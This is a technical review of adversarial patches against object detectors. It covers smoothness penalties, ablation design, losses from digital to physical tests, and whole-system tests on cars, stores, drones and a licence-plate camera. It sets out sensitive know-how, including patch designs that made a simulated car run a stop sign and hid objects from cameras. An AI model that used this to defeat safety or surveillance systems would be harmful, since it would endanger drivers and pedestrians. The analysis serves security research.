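Random scaling and blur in EOT already discourage fine detail, so TV may be partly redundant. But they can leave detail from the patch's random starting values. Suppose the renderer always averages a two-pixel patch into one pixel. The attack loss then has the same gradient for both pixels, so they change by the same amount. Any difference between their starting values stays until one of them reaches the limit of its range. Even a very small TV weight removes that difference without weakening the attack.

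The TV weight matters for detail that survives rendering in some views but not in others. Training on a wider range of sizes should leave less of this detail for TV to remove, but this is an inference, because Woo and Lee ran their whole TV sweep with a single set of transformations. The closest measurement is from the superpixel study, where switching TV on or off made almost no difference when the patch already consisted of uniform regions.

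Some smoothing may also happen in the code without appearing in the objective. *patch_transformer.py*, a published program file for pasting patches into images, first replaces every colour value with the median of the 7 by 7 square around it. A lone bright pixel on a dark background disappears, because 48 of the 49 values are dark. But a one-pixel checkerboard passes through unchanged, because each square contains 25 pixels of the centre's colour and 24 of the other. A designer who trains with such a filter needs to print the filtered patch, because the unfiltered one will include specks that the filter removed during training.

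The same file randomly changes contrast, brightness and noise, then clips the result. A colour channel at full strength exceeds the limit in half of the draws and then gets no gradient from the attack. The penalties still apply in every draw, so for the most saturated colours they are effectively about twice as strong relative to the attack. Du and colleagues give the same ranges for these changes and for rotation, but mention no median filter.

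TV and NPS can pull in opposite directions. Suppose only black (0) and white (1) are on the printable list, and two neighbouring pixels have values of 0.45 and 0.55. NPS pushes them towards black and white, while TV pulls them together. Moving them to 0 and 1 lowers NPS by 0.9 and raises TV by 0.9, so the weighted sum of the two terms falls only if the NPS weight δ is greater than the TV weight γ. If both terms are normalised the same way, an NPS weight of 0.01 is easily outweighed by a TV weight of 2.5.

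Nobody seems to have measured this conflict directly. Leonenkova and colleagues always switched TV and NPS on together, and the superpixel study tested them in separate comparisons. Woo and Lee kept the NPS weight fixed. They acknowledge that this hides the interaction and leave a joint ablation of the two weights to future work.

Universality probably makes a given TV weight more restrictive. Averaging over many images cancels gradients that differ between them, while the penalty stays the same. As shown earlier, a bright square of side $b$ survives only if each of its pixels helps the attack by more than $4\gamma/b$. If averaging over varied scenes halves that help, the smallest surviving square becomes twice as wide. A weight that Sharif and colleagues might have chosen for a single face could therefore flatten a universal patch. But detail that works in only a few images is less useful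 to a universal patch, so the patch may lose less when TV removes it. Both effects follow from the gradients, but these studies don't test either directly.

A larger patch can recover some of the attack strength lost to the penalties. This is again an inference, because Fendley and colleagues measured the effect of size alone. If a patch covers twice the width and height in the image, about four times as many image pixels pass gradients back to it, so the attack loss can counteract a given penalty more strongly. The camera also captures more of the patch's detail. An experiment would have to vary size and weights together to show how much extra area makes up for a stricter penalty.

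### Budgets, schedules and Pareto fronts

A designer can also set a limit on roughness directly:

$$\min_P\;\mathbb{E}_{x,t}\big[L(R_t(x,P))\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{TV}(P)\le\tau.$$

The budget τ describes the patch itself, so it means the same thing whatever the attack loss or detector, as long as the TV formula and resolution stay the same. At a smooth optimum, each budget has a matching weight,

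$$\gamma=-\frac{dL^*}{d\tau},$$

where $L^*$ is the lowest attack loss possible within the budget. The weight is thus the amount of attack loss that one more unit of roughness would save. A program can find it during training by raising γ whenever TV is over budget and lowering it whenever TV is under. The lower bound that Zhu and colleagues use comes close to this, because with a large enough weight the patch will settle near the bound.

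Clipping, superpixels and fixed palettes are constraints that hold at every step, so they don't need to be weighted against the other terms. But a constraint that is too tight can weaken the attack a lot, with no weight to make the tradeoff visible.

Schedules change the weights during training. Starting with a weak smoothness penalty would let the optimiser find an effective pattern before smoothing it, while starting with a strong one would make it settle the coarse layout first. The closest example is Lei and colleagues' temporary use of frequency weights early in training, but the figures in that comparison are doubtful, so it is weak evidence. Zhu and colleagues adjust the relative weights of the detectors during training but keep the TV weight at 2.5.

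Multi-objective methods search for a set of good compromises instead of one. A patch is Pareto-efficient if no other patch is at least as good on every aim and better on at least one. The patch that Woo and Lee trained without TV was not Pareto-efficient, since the one trained with a weight of 40 was both smoother and stronger. In their digital results, the trade-off begins only at a weight of about 1.0 or lower.

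Trying many weights can miss some efficient patches. Suppose there are only three possible patches:

| Patch | Attack loss | Mean TV | Total at γ = 8 | Total at γ = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rough | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Medium | 0.6 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 1.05 |
| Smooth | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

All three patches are Pareto-efficient, but no weight γ selects the medium one, because it beats the rough patch only if γ is above 10 and the smooth patch only if γ is below 7.5. A small increase in γ can therefore switch the optimiser from the roughest patch to the smoothest. A TV budget of 0.05 would select the medium patch directly.

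Woo and Lee cite a 2025 method by Li and colleagues that uses Pareto efficiency to balance attack strength against the area of a patch placed in the background of aerial scenes. This does not show how strength, smoothness and printability trade off against one another.

### What a fair ablation needs

Testing TV and NPS properly takes at least four kinds of patch: one with neither penalty, one with each alone, and one with both. If $A$ is the detector's AP under attack, the interaction is

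$$I=A_{\text{both}}-A_{\text{TV}}-A_{\text{NPS}}+A_{\text{neither}}.$$

An interaction of zero means the effect of one penalty doesn't depend on the other. Many papers remove each term once from the complete method, but this can't measure the interaction because it leaves out the patch with neither penalty.

Measuring an interaction takes many training runs. The two superpixel patches differed by 6 points of AP, probably by chance, which suggests a standard deviation of about 4.2 points between runs, though one pair gives only a rough estimate. With $k$ runs of each of the four kinds of patch, the standard error of the interaction is $2 \times 4.2/\sqrt{k}$. That is nearly 5 points with three runs of each kind. Reducing it to 2.5 points takes about 12 runs of each kind, or 48 patches in total.

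Those runs should start from different random patterns. The superpixel study used one fixed random seed to compare patches with and without TV, which keeps the starting point equal but can't show whether the result holds for other starting points. Na and colleagues compared three kinds of starting pattern for 21 target classes. Average success hardly differed (24% to 26%), but patches that started from the target's typical colour levelled off after about 86 passes through the data, compared with 140 for those that started grey. Stopping every run early could make one version look weaker only because it improves more slowly.

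Each version also needs equal tuning. Removing NPS may change the best TV weight, so a comparison that keeps the old weight favours the complete method. Trying more settings for one version is also unfair. For example, if seven weights were equally good and results varied by 4.2 points between runs, the best of seven runs would look about 5.7 points stronger than a typical one. Designers can avoid this by choosing the weights first, then training new patches with new seeds for the comparison.

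The last step is to print patches of every kind, picked at random from the finished runs rather than by digital score. Showing patches on a screen, as the superpixel study did with a black screen and random noise as controls, makes it easy to compare many TV weights at the same position and angle. Testing NPS requires printed patches, because NPS is meant to limit printing errors, which don't occur on a screen.

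## How much strength does a patch lose in the physical world, and where?

A printed patch usually does less than the same patch pasted into images, but the raw difference between the two success rates can mislead, because the effect of merely covering the object can change outside the computer too. If $S$ is the success rate of the trained patch and $C$ that of a control patch, the pattern itself loses

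$$(S_{\text{digital}}-C_{\text{digital}})-(S_{\text{physical}}-C_{\text{physical}}).$$

Suppose a patch hides 90% of people digitally and 50% in photographs, while a grey square hides 40% digitally and 10% in photographs. The patch's success rate drops by 40 percentage points, but the pattern's own contribution, measured as the patch's lead over the grey square, drops only from 50 points to 40.

### Posters, shirts and paper dolls

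Wu and colleagues printed ten patches as posters and photographed each one in 15 places, from two distances and with someone holding it at two heights. With control photographs of people without posters, they took 630 pictures. Four of the patches had done well digitally, and three were variants of the YOLOv2 patch. The other three were controls: a white poster, a detail from a Seurat painting that resembles the YOLOv2 patch, and the YOLOv2 patch held upside down.

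The trained patches impaired detection more than the controls did, but less than in digital tests. How much strength they lost varied a lot between detectors. In digital tests, the YOLOv2 patch had cut the AP of FPN, a version of Faster R-CNN, from 82.2% to 21.5%. With posters, FPN was the most robust detector, and its performance fell only slightly. FCOS, which Wu and colleagues had never trained against, was the most vulnerable. The control posters did not fool FCOS, so covering the person can't explain its vulnerability.

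Patches that did well digitally also tended to do well as posters. Some of this agreement is expected, because the posters included controls that should do badly in both settings. Comparing only the trained patches would be more useful to someone deciding which patch to print. Even a perfect correlation would predict only how the patches rank, not how often the best one works as a poster.

The shirt experiment tested eight designs in ten places. In each place, a person wore each shirt facing towards and away from the camera at two distances, giving 360 photographs including controls. The best shirts, printed with the YOLOv2 patch, succeeded about half the time against YOLOv2 and did not transfer well to other detectors. Each design appeared in 40 photographs, so the standard error of a 50% success rate is about 8 percentage points, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to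 65%.

Shirts with larger patterns worked better than shirts with smaller ones, and repeating the patch in mirror image to cover the whole shirt did not make it less effective. The shirts looked more effective when measured by AP than by success rate, because detectors that found the wearer often drew several fragmented boxes. FCOS, the detector that posters fooled most easily, was quite robust to shirts. Wu and colleagues suggest this is because a patterned shirt looks more like the clothing in FCOS's training images than a poster does.

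They considered three explanations for the loss of strength. The camera and image compression may change the pattern, a large print may differ in colour and texture from the digital file, or digital pasting may leave artefacts at the patch's border that help the attack. To test these explanations, they used the paper dolls, small printed figures made from 20 COCO photographs. The dolls fooled YOLOv2 only slightly more often than the posters did, so large-format printing and life-size scenes probably account for little of the loss. But if they photographed each doll only once per patch, the standard error could be as high as 11 points, enough to hide a fairly large difference.

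Wu and colleagues blame the gap mainly on the imaging process, but the doll test can't separate the camera's effect from that of pasting artefacts, because a paper patch laid on a photograph has no digitally pasted border. One way to separate them would be to print each digitally patched picture as a single sheet and photograph it, which would keep the border artefacts and add only the printer and camera. If single sheets fooled the detector much more often than dolls, the artefacts would account for much of the gap.

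### Patches on and around cars

In the aerial experiments, Woo and Lee found that strips around a car lowered its objectness score by 85.51% in digital tests, compared with 72.59% for a patch on the roof. The roof patch was stronger when the patches were printed.

The 2026 paper's physical measurements come from Du and colleagues, so it is not a second physical test, and its digital percentages are for different patches from the ones that were printed. But the reversal also appears within the earlier study, where the strips were more effective digitally (81.4% against 71.2%).

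Du and colleagues printed the patches on coated paper and filmed three cars from the tenth floor of a building beside a street and from a drone 60 metres above a car park. They report an objectness score ratio, the car's average score with the patch divided by its average score without it. A lower ratio means a stronger patch.

| Place and car | Conditions | Roof patch | Strips around the car |
|---|---|---|---|
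| Street, grey | Sun, parked | 0.251 | 0.429 |
| Street, grey | Shade, parked | 0.255 | – |
| Street, grey | Sun and shade, moving | 0.343 | – |
| Street, white | Sun, parked | 0.285 | 0.748 |
| Street, white | Shade, parked | 0.197 | – |
| Street, white | Sun and shade, moving | 0.286 | – |
| Car park, grey | Sun, parked | 0.509 | – |
| Car park, blue | Shade, parked | 0.208 | – |
| Car park, white | Sun, parked | 0.746 | – |

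On the street, the printed roof patch lost almost none of its strength. Its ratios correspond to reductions of 66% to 80%, compared with 71.2% in the digital test. The reduction from the strips fell from 81.4% in the digital test to 57% on the grey car and 25% on the white one. The digital measure averages each car's own percentage drop, so it differs slightly from the physical one, but this is unlikely to explain such a large change.

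In the car park, the roof patch did much worse. It had lowered scores by 87.8% in the digital test, but the printed patches lowered them by 79% on the blue car, 49% on the grey one and only 25% on the white one. A random pattern had lowered scores by 51.3% in the digital car-park test, more than the printed patches did on the grey and white cars. Du and colleagues did not print a random pattern, so it's unclear how much the trained pattern contributed there. For the white car in the sun, moving the roof patch from the street to the car park made as much difference as replacing it with strips on the street, although each site had its own patch.

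Woo and Lee suggest that the strips depend on a precise position relative to the car, which small placement errors and changes of view disturb, whereas a roof patch moves with the car. The strips were tested only on two parked cars, so movement can't explain these results. Small placement errors also seem an incomplete explanation, because training already included patch rotations of up to 20°, which move the ends of a strip by more than half a metre.

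The shape of the strips may matter more. Each was 3.2 metres long and 20 centimetres wide. If one metre of ground covers 10 pixels, a strip is 2 pixels wide, while the roof patch is about 12 by 8 pixels. Slight blur mixes the whole strip with the road but affects mainly the edges of the roof patch. Seen from the tenth floor, the car may also have hidden part of a strip on its far side, which could not happen to a strip pasted on top of the image.

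Printed patches can evidently work when placed around a target. In *Contextual adversarial attack against aerial detection in the physical world*, Lian, Wang and colleagues (2023) studied the attention maps of aerial detectors and found that the area around a target is important for detection. They designed patches for that area and report that the attacks were strong in real scenes and transferred between detectors. The reversal on the street may therefore be due more to the thin strips than to placing patches around a car.

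### Cardboard figures with screens

Printed patches are difficult to compare because the light changes and people move and hold each poster slightly differently. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* avoids this by showing every patch on the same screen, mounted on life-sized cardboard figures in a laboratory with controlled lighting. The researchers filmed six figures from distances of 2 to 9 metres, at angles of up to 45° to either side and 20° above or below. For each patch, they took the highest detection score in each frame and averaged these scores.

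The patch generally had less effect as the camera moved away. This is expected, since at 9 metres it covers only about a twentieth of the image area it covers at 2 metres. But on some figures the scores jumped up and down between neighbouring distances. The researchers suggest ambient light and losses in the camera as possible causes, though ambient light seems less likely in a laboratory that controls it.

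Sampling by the camera is a more plausible cause. In the checkerboard example, moving the camera's grid by one patch pixel turned a high-contrast pattern grey, and a small change in distance can shift the alignment similarly. When the patch is photographed on a screen, the screen's pixel grid can also interfere with the camera's and produce false stripes, which would not happen with a print. Repeating each measurement with the camera moved by a few millimetres would show how much of the variation is due to distance.

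The study also tried the patches on real people, who turned, moved sideways and stretched their limbs. Both the superpixel patch and the patch by Thys and colleagues failed in most of the tests with rotation or sideways movement. The poses differed slightly between the two patches, so these tests can't show which is better.

The researchers also tested physical transfer to detectors not used in training, but write that the results were "not good enough to be reported". Digitally, the superpixel patches had transferred well to the two smallest YOLOv5 models. Wu and colleagues' shirts also transferred badly, and their posters fooled FCOS but barely affected FPN.

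Printing and photography may reduce transfer more than white-box success because detection depends on a threshold. Suppose a person scores 0.9 without a patch, and detectors report anyone who scores at least 0.5. A patch lowers the score by 0.7 on the training detector and by 0.5 on another, so both miss the person. If printing and photography remove 30% of each reduction, the scores become 0.41 and 0.55. The training detector still misses the person, but the other now detects them because the patch had less margin there.

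### Realistic tests without printing

Physical experiments are too slow to cover thousands of scenes, so Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues built *REAP*, a benchmark that simulates patches on 14,651 real traffic signs in 8,433 street photographs. For each sign, they estimated how a flat patch would look from the camera's position and in the photograph's lighting. They model the lighting by changing each patch pixel value $P$ to $aP+b$, where $b$ is the 20th percentile of the sign's pixel values and $a$ is the difference between the 80th and 20th percentiles. On a shaded sign where these percentiles are 0.1 and 0.4, black becomes 0.1 and white becomes 0.4, so the patch keeps only 30% of its contrast.

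Hingun and colleagues compared this realistic test with a simpler one, like those common in earlier work. The simpler test rotates one clean drawing of each type of sign by up to 15° and pastes it onto background photographs. The table gives attack success rates in per cent for three detectors, with the simple test first and the realistic one second.

| Patch | Faster R-CNN | YOLOF | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|
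| One, 10 by 10 inches | 73.1 / 39.2 | 88.6 / 38.9 | 56.9 / 28.0 |
| One, 10 by 20 inches | 88.3 / 56.1 | 91.1 / 52.8 | 72.6 / 38.4 |
| Two, 10 by 20 inches | 99.6 / 82.0 | 100.0 / 86.1 | 96.4 / 83.5 |

The simple test overstated the success rate in every case, by 13 to 50 percentage points. The gap was smallest for the largest patches, which were stronger than they needed to be. The simple test also poorly predicted which types of sign were easiest to attack. This is consistent with the correlation Wu and colleagues found, because they compared different patches on people, whereas Hingun and colleagues compared different signs.

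Hingun and colleagues also trained the patches differently for the two tests. They trained the patches for the simple test on the same drawings they used to test them, and those for the realistic test on 50 photographs per sign type. Some of the gap therefore arises because it is harder to fool a detector on many different real signs than on one drawing.

Removing the realistic lighting raised the success rate by 23 percentage points on YOLOF and 14 on Faster R-CNN, more than simplifying the geometry did. Yuan and Zhang found that geometric changes matter most, but they moved the camera all around an object, while drivers mostly see signs from roughly in front. Removing the lighting step also leaves a patch at full brightness on a sign that may be in shade, which is a larger error than ordinary variation in daylight. Training with random colour changes didn't make the patches noticeably stronger.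 Faster R-CNN missed 15.4% of signs without such training and 15.5% to 16.1% with it. This suggests that the patches were losing contrast that this training could not restore.

REAP is still a digital test. To check its realism, the researchers photographed 44 pairs of signs with and without a real patch. Rendering the patch in perspective placed its corners more accurately than only moving and scaling it. The best lighting method had a typical colour error of about 0.11, apparently on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers did not compare how often real and rendered patches fooled a detector. The patch's physical size is also uncertain, because the benchmark assumes one standard size for each type of sign. A 10-inch patch spans 42% of the width of a 24-inch stop sign but only 21% of a 48-inch one.

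Yuan and Zhang compared predicted success rates with those of printed patches. Their system, AdvScene, reconstructs a real scene from photographs as a cloud of small coloured blobs, attaches a fixed patch to an object's surface and renders the result from any viewpoint. The table shows the difference between predicted and printed-patch success rates, in percentage points, for AdvScene and for a test that warps a flat patch and pastes it into the picture. A positive number means that the test overstated success.

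| Distance | Angle from head-on | Pasted patch | Reconstructed scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | Under 15° | −12.6 | −4.0 |
| Under 1 m | 15° to 45° | +27.4 | +1.5 |
| Under 1 m | Over 45° | +59.7 | −0.2 |
| 1 to 3 m | Under 15° | −16.2 | +3.0 |
| 1 to 3 m | 15° to 45° | −1.8 | +4.4 |
| 1 to 3 m | Over 45° | −11.3 | −5.3 |
| Over 3 m | Under 15° | −10.8 | +17.5 |
| Over 3 m | 15° to 45° | −11.9 | +14.6 |

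The reconstruction is clearly better up close but overestimates the patch's success rate beyond 3 metres, which Yuan and Zhang attribute to small objects and errors in the estimated camera position. They report an overall agreement of 99.30%, calculated as 100% minus the difference between the two average success rates. This overstates the accuracy because errors in opposite directions cancel. Always guessing a success rate of 50% would score 95.3%, higher than the pasted patch's 93.54%. The mean absolute error across the table is a better measure of accuracy, at 6.3 percentage points for the reconstruction and 19.0 for the pasted patch.

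Yuan and Zhang then tested fixed patches in 59 scenes of single objects and 28 driving scenes, with 2,457 views of each. Patches meant to produce a chosen label worked best near the view used to train them and quickly lost strength as the camera moved away. Patches that only had to cause some error, or hide an object, worked over a wider range. Larger patches succeeded more often but still failed at long distances and steep angles.

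In the driving scenes, the results depended on the direction of the shift. A camera on a car sees a roadside sign from one side, so a shift one way makes the view steeper and a shift the other way makes it more direct. In another test, patches trained on an object in one scene almost never produced the chosen label on the same kind of object in another scene. These patches were trained from a single view, without averaging over scenes, so their failure isn't evidence against universal patches.

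The large experiment changed one aspect of the view at a time, so it can't show what happens when a camera is both farther away and off to one side. The validation photographs covered only an image classifier and patches aimed at a chosen label, so the results for hiding objects from detectors were not checked physically.

### What a physical claim has to report

A credible claim needs a success rate and the number of tests. Zhu and colleagues say that their printed patches consistently achieved high success rates, but they support this with example pictures and no counts. Real pictures can still be unrepresentative. In a photograph from Du and colleagues, strips around a car lowered its score from 0.914 to 0.288, a ratio of 0.315. The average ratios for the two cars tested with strips were 0.429 and 0.748, so the strips lowered the score more in this photograph than they did on average for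 either car.

The number of pictures can also exaggerate the amount of evidence, because pictures taken at the same place tend to succeed or fail together. If there are $n$ pictures in groups of $m$, and ρ is the correlation between outcomes within a group, they carry about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent pictures. Each poster in the experiment by Wu and colleagues appeared in 60 photographs, four at each of 15 places. If ρ were 0.5, these would be worth 24 independent photographs, and the standard error of a 50% success rate would rise from 6.5 to about 10 percentage points.

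The effect is much larger for video. Du and colleagues recorded 4,699 frames of patched cars on the street, just over three minutes at 25 frames per second. If these came from eight recordings of equal length, and ρ were again 0.5, they would be equivalent to only about 16 independent frames. Papers should therefore report how many objects, places, separate recordings and printed copies they used, and treat these, rather than the frames, as the sample.

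Tests also need to measure the object without a patch and with a printed control under the same conditions. Yuan and Zhang subtract the failure rate without a patch from the failure rate with one, which matters at long range, where a model often fails anyway. Only the printed control separates the effect of the pattern from the effect of covering the object.

Papers should report success rates separately for each viewing condition, because an overall rate depends on where the photographer stood. In Yuan and Zhang's nearly head-on photographs, success fell by more than half beyond 3 metres, so taking more photographs up close would have raised the average without changing the patch. Distance in metres also means little without the lens and image resolution, so a paper should give the patch's width in pixels in the image the model receives. It should also give the camera model and exposure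 settings, because the same print can work on one camera and fail on another.

To measure how much strength a patch loses, researchers need to test the same patch digitally and physically, with the same model, threshold and definition of success. They should fix the threshold before looking at the photographs. Wu and colleagues set the threshold at zero for YOLOv2 and chose the other detectors' thresholds by their performance on a separate set of ordinary images, so the thresholds could not be tuned to favour the attack. Printing several patches from separate training runs would show whether a result comes from the method or from one lucky pattern.

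Papers should report numbers for failed tests too. The cut-out study left out its physical transfer results, so readers can't tell whether its patches succeeded against other detectors a quarter of the time or never.

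## Do patches that work in experiments defeat deployed systems?

In a product, the detector is one part of a longer chain. The camera delivers perhaps 20 or 30 frames a second, the detector scores each one, and the system discards scores below a threshold. Tracking software links the remaining detections over time, and other software then determines whether to brake, charge a customer or save a picture. That software may also use a second sensor, and a person may check the result. The attacker usually doesn't know the model or the threshold, and the manufacturer can change both in an update.

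### Ten frames in a row

Suppose a patch fools a detector in 90% of frames, but the system needs only one good frame to register the object. If the frames are independent, the chance of fooling ten in a row is

$$0.9^{10}\approx 0.35.$$

Over 30 frames, about a second of video, it falls to 4%.

Real frames aren't independent, and the dependence can help or hurt the attacker. Suppose an object approaches a camera ten times, with ten frames per approach, and the patch fools the detector in 90 of the 100 frames. If an attack succeeds only when the object stays hidden for the whole approach, the success rate is 90% when all ten failures fall in one approach and zero when each approach contains one failure.

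A patch's failures cluster in one camera approach when they are caused by a condition specific to that approach, such as the light. If the patch works poorly at a certain distance or angle, failures are spread across all approaches, because every approaching camera passes through that distance or angle. Yuan and Zhang's printed patches, for example, almost never worked up close at a steep angle.

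An attacker who wants the system to report something false may need to succeed in only one frame. With a success rate of 10% per frame, the chance of at least one success in ten independent frames is 65%. If the successes tend to occur together, that chance falls towards 10%.

### Stopping at a stop sign

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested whether stop-sign attacks would make a self-driving car run the sign. They filmed printed signs from 4 to 45 metres away and measured how often four detectors missed them at each distance. A driving simulator then dropped the same share of detections at random, while the tracker, route planner and brake controls ran normally. None of the five combinations of attack and detector made the car run the sign at 25, 30 or 35 mph, even though the strongest had a success rate of 71.2%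 per frame.

The 71.2% figure overstates the attack's effect. It averages nine distance ranges, and the detector, YOLOv2, failed to detect even an unaltered sign beyond 20 metres. The same calculation gives a "success rate" of 66.4% for the unaltered sign, so the attack added less than 5 percentage points.

Some of the other attacks hid the sign at long range but failed closer in, while the car still had room to stop. At 30 mph the car needs about 15 metres to brake. Between 15 and 20 metres, YOLOv3 detected the sign in 90.4% of frames under one attack, so the tracker had already registered it by the time the car had to brake.

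Wang, Luo and colleagues then changed the distribution of views used in training. Earlier attacks had sampled all sign sizes equally often, but as a car approaches, a sign appears small for much longer than it appears large. They trained the new patches with sizes in realistic proportions and left out distances too short for the car to stop. The table shows the percentage of frames in which YOLOv5 missed the sign.

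| Sign | 5–10 m | 10–15 m | 15–20 m | 20–25 m | 25–30 m | 30–35 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.3 | 10.6 | 47.7 |
| Original attack | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 11.8 | 51.6 | 96.1 |
| Redesigned attack | 0 | 4.3 | 47.2 | 93.4 | 99.7 | 100 |
| Redesigned attack with TV | 51.7 | 42.1 | 26.3 | 23.8 | 66.1 | 97.7 |

With the redesigned attack, the simulated car ran the stop sign in 80% of runs at 30 mph and in all runs at 35 mph. At 25 mph, it could brake later and always stopped. Adding a TV penalty to the attack raised the violation rate at that speed to 10%. The penalty made the patch much stronger up close and much weaker between 15 and 30 metres, the opposite of what the usual argument about smoothness and distance implies. The researchers tested only one patch of each kind, so this difference could be chance.

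The finding that earlier attacks had no effect on the car also depends on the test conditions. At 35 mph, with other settings for the tracker and brakes, one of the original attacks caused violations in 18% of runs on average. An earlier adversarial T-shirt, unmodified, led the simulated car to hit a pedestrian in 60% to 100% of runs at that speed, depending on the detector. The simulator also dropped each detection independently, which makes long streaks of misses rarer than if neighbouring frames failed together. The study may therefore understate what some patches could do on a road.

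### Four commercial cars

Members of the same group later tested four recent car models from major brands in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024). They rebuilt three published attacks (RP2, SIB and FTE), trained each on two public detectors, and drove the cars past altered signs in an empty rooftop car park. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

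Of 30 combinations of attack, training model, car and sign type, 28 failed in all three runs. The other two, both against the stop-sign function of the same car, succeeded in all three. The success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers' tests of transfer to other models.

| Attack | Transfer success in the original paper (%) | Success on commercial cars (%) |
|---|---|---|
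| RP2 | 18.9 | 10 |
| SIB | 46.1 | 10 |
| FTE | 89.8 | 0 |

Published transfer rates evidently did little to predict which product would fail. The attack with the highest published transfer rate fooled none of the cars, although its paper had reported success on a commercial vehicle. The attack with the weakest published results completely defeated one car's stop-sign recognition.

A single zero in three runs proves little, because an attack that works 60% of the time would still fail every run in about one in 16 sets of three runs, but 28 zeros are hard to attribute to bad luck. The cars also drove at only 5 mph for safety, so they took about 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres, compared with 4.5 seconds at 25 mph. The cameras therefore had far more chances to detect the sign than they would in traffic, which probably made it harder to hide.

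Wang, Xie and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That figure counts all sales by five brands, although they tested one model each from four of them.

They also found that three of the four cars remember signs. After seeing a sign for one second, these cars still acted on it when it had been out of sight for a minute, and forgot it only once they had passed its position. A hiding attack must therefore succeed throughout the approach, while a false sign needs to fool the car only briefly. If the approach has $m$ stretches, each long enough for the car to memorise a sign, and an attack succeeds in stretch $j$ with probability $f_j$, the chances over the whole approach are

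$$\text{hiding}=\prod_{j=1}^{m} f_j,\qquad \text{false sign}=1-\prod_{j=1}^{m}(1-f_j).$$

With five stretches and a 50% success rate in each, hiding succeeds 3% of the time and a false sign 97%.

The researchers applied this model to measurements of printed signs on public detectors. Against the detector used to train it, RP2 had an average success rate of 56.8% per frame but an estimated 6.6% over a whole approach. The corresponding rates were 87.1% and 45.1% for SIB, and 47.5% and 5.2% for FTE. SIB's false-sign version had an estimated rate of 87.6%, and 64.2% on detectors not used to train it.

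These estimates multiply probabilities as if the stretches were independent, and some divide a 30-metre approach into more than 50 stretches, so they may underestimate how often hiding attacks succeed. But RP2 worked in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres, and a weak stretch like that would make a hiding attack less likely to succeed whether or not the stretches are independent.

Wang, Xie and colleagues suggest that memory of detected signs may be a major reason attacks fail on real cars, but their results give this little support. The car that two attacks fooled has this memory, and the one car without it resisted all six attacks tried on it. The patches may instead have transferred badly to the cars' unknown models.

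This study did not show the cars false signs, which the model predicts would be the easier attack. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports consistently fooling one commercial car's speed-limit sign recognition in real driving, without access to the car's recognition model. That fits the prediction, but the result covers only one system, which is now several years old.

### Shops, drones and robots

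Na and colleagues built a test shelf to study attacks on unmanned stores, using a webcam, real snacks and realistic models of fruit. They printed patches for three attacks on a YOLOv5 detector: hiding a product, making a nonexistent product appear, and changing one product into another. They tested five products from each dataset and ran each case for 150 consecutive frames.

| Attack | Success on snacks (% of frames) | Success on fruit (% of frames) |
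|---|---|---|
| Hiding | 69.1 | 77.6 |
| Creating a false product | 24.0 | 44.6 |
| Changing the product | 10.1 | 10.2 |

Depending on a shop's software, false products might be a greater threat than hidden ones, even though hiding works in more frames. A snack hidden in 69% of frames is still visible in about 46 of 150, so a checkout that combines detections over time could still charge for it. A false product that appears in 24% of frames could add an extra item to the bill. These percentages are averages over easy and hard cases, and some false products never appeared.

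The test had one camera and one detector, with no payment system, weight sensor or staff. Na and colleagues point out that store operators have been replacing depth cameras and weight sensors with ordinary cameras to cut costs, which would make real stores more like the test shelf.

The researchers tested printed patches only on the detector used to train them. In digital tests without access to the attacked model, patches trained on Faster R-CNN hid about half of the snacks from YOLOv5, while random noise hid a third. The rate rose to 71.7% when the researchers trained patches on a substitute model that had learned from the attacked model's outputs. But the substitute was also a YOLOv5 model, so some of the gain may have come from its similar design. Patches trained on Faster R-CNN that were meant to create or change a product succeeded only about 1% of the time.

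Attacks can also target tracking. USENIX's *VehicleSec '25 Demo and Poster Session* (2025) describes FlyTrap, an umbrella with an adversarial pattern that makes a drone follow its target too closely, which could cause a collision or let someone capture the drone. The attack works through the drone's continuous reaction to what it sees.

Robot-control models may be vulnerable in a similar way, because many of them turn camera images directly into movements. The evidence is still limited. Lee and colleagues lured a robot arm only in simulation, and *TRAP* counted disrupted reasoning steps, which do not necessarily lead to harmful movements.

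Researchers still do not routinely test the whole system. In 2026, Zhu and colleagues put patches on trucks in a driving simulator, but they used the simulator to generate images for the detectors and did not measure whether a car would brake.

### The patterned car and the clothing

In August 2026, the security specialist Bill Swearingen presented noRecognition, a project that uses a trained model to generate patterns meant to defeat surveillance software. At the DEF CON security conference in Las Vegas, he wrapped a Toyota Yaris in one of these patterns and drove it past a live Flock Safety licence-plate camera. According to *An "invisible" car?* (Cluley, 2026), the camera recorded the car but its detection software logged nothing. Swearingen told TechCrunch that the test proved that the pattern worked, though the wheels had been a problem.

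A video by the car channel Donut Media, which Carscoops (2026) described in September, shows a less clear result. With only the body wrapped, the camera still detected the car, and at some moments the pattern seemed to have no effect. The camera missed the car only after the team had covered the windows as well. Swearingen says the camera saves a picture only when its confidence score for a vehicle is at least 75%, and the unwrapped car had scored over 90%. The pattern therefore only had to lower the car's score to below 75%.

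The demonstration shows that one deployed camera missed one heavily covered car. It can't show how much the pattern contributed, because covering the windows hides features that help identify a car, whatever the wrap looks like. A plain wrap over the same surfaces would have served as a control, but Carscoops doesn't mention one.

The broader claims rest on digital tests. Cluley reports that Swearingen ran 31 million tests and says he can beat 11 open-source detection algorithms, including software used in police body cameras and face recognition. Swearingen is more modest in Fast Company Middle East's *AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?*, where he says he has beaten every model he has tested but is still looking for one pattern that works on many models. If beating the 11 models takes different patterns, that would not help someone who walks past several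 kinds of camera in one shirt.

The clothing is even harder to assess. Swearingen planned 50 of each garment, each with a pattern made for one person, so testing one shirt would not directly measure how well another works. He keeps the strongest patterns offline so that camera makers can't train against them, but this also prevents outside researchers from testing them. Another public demonstration that August tested Simon Weckert's patterned shirt against the open-source detector YOLO, so it can't show how a commercial camera would respond.

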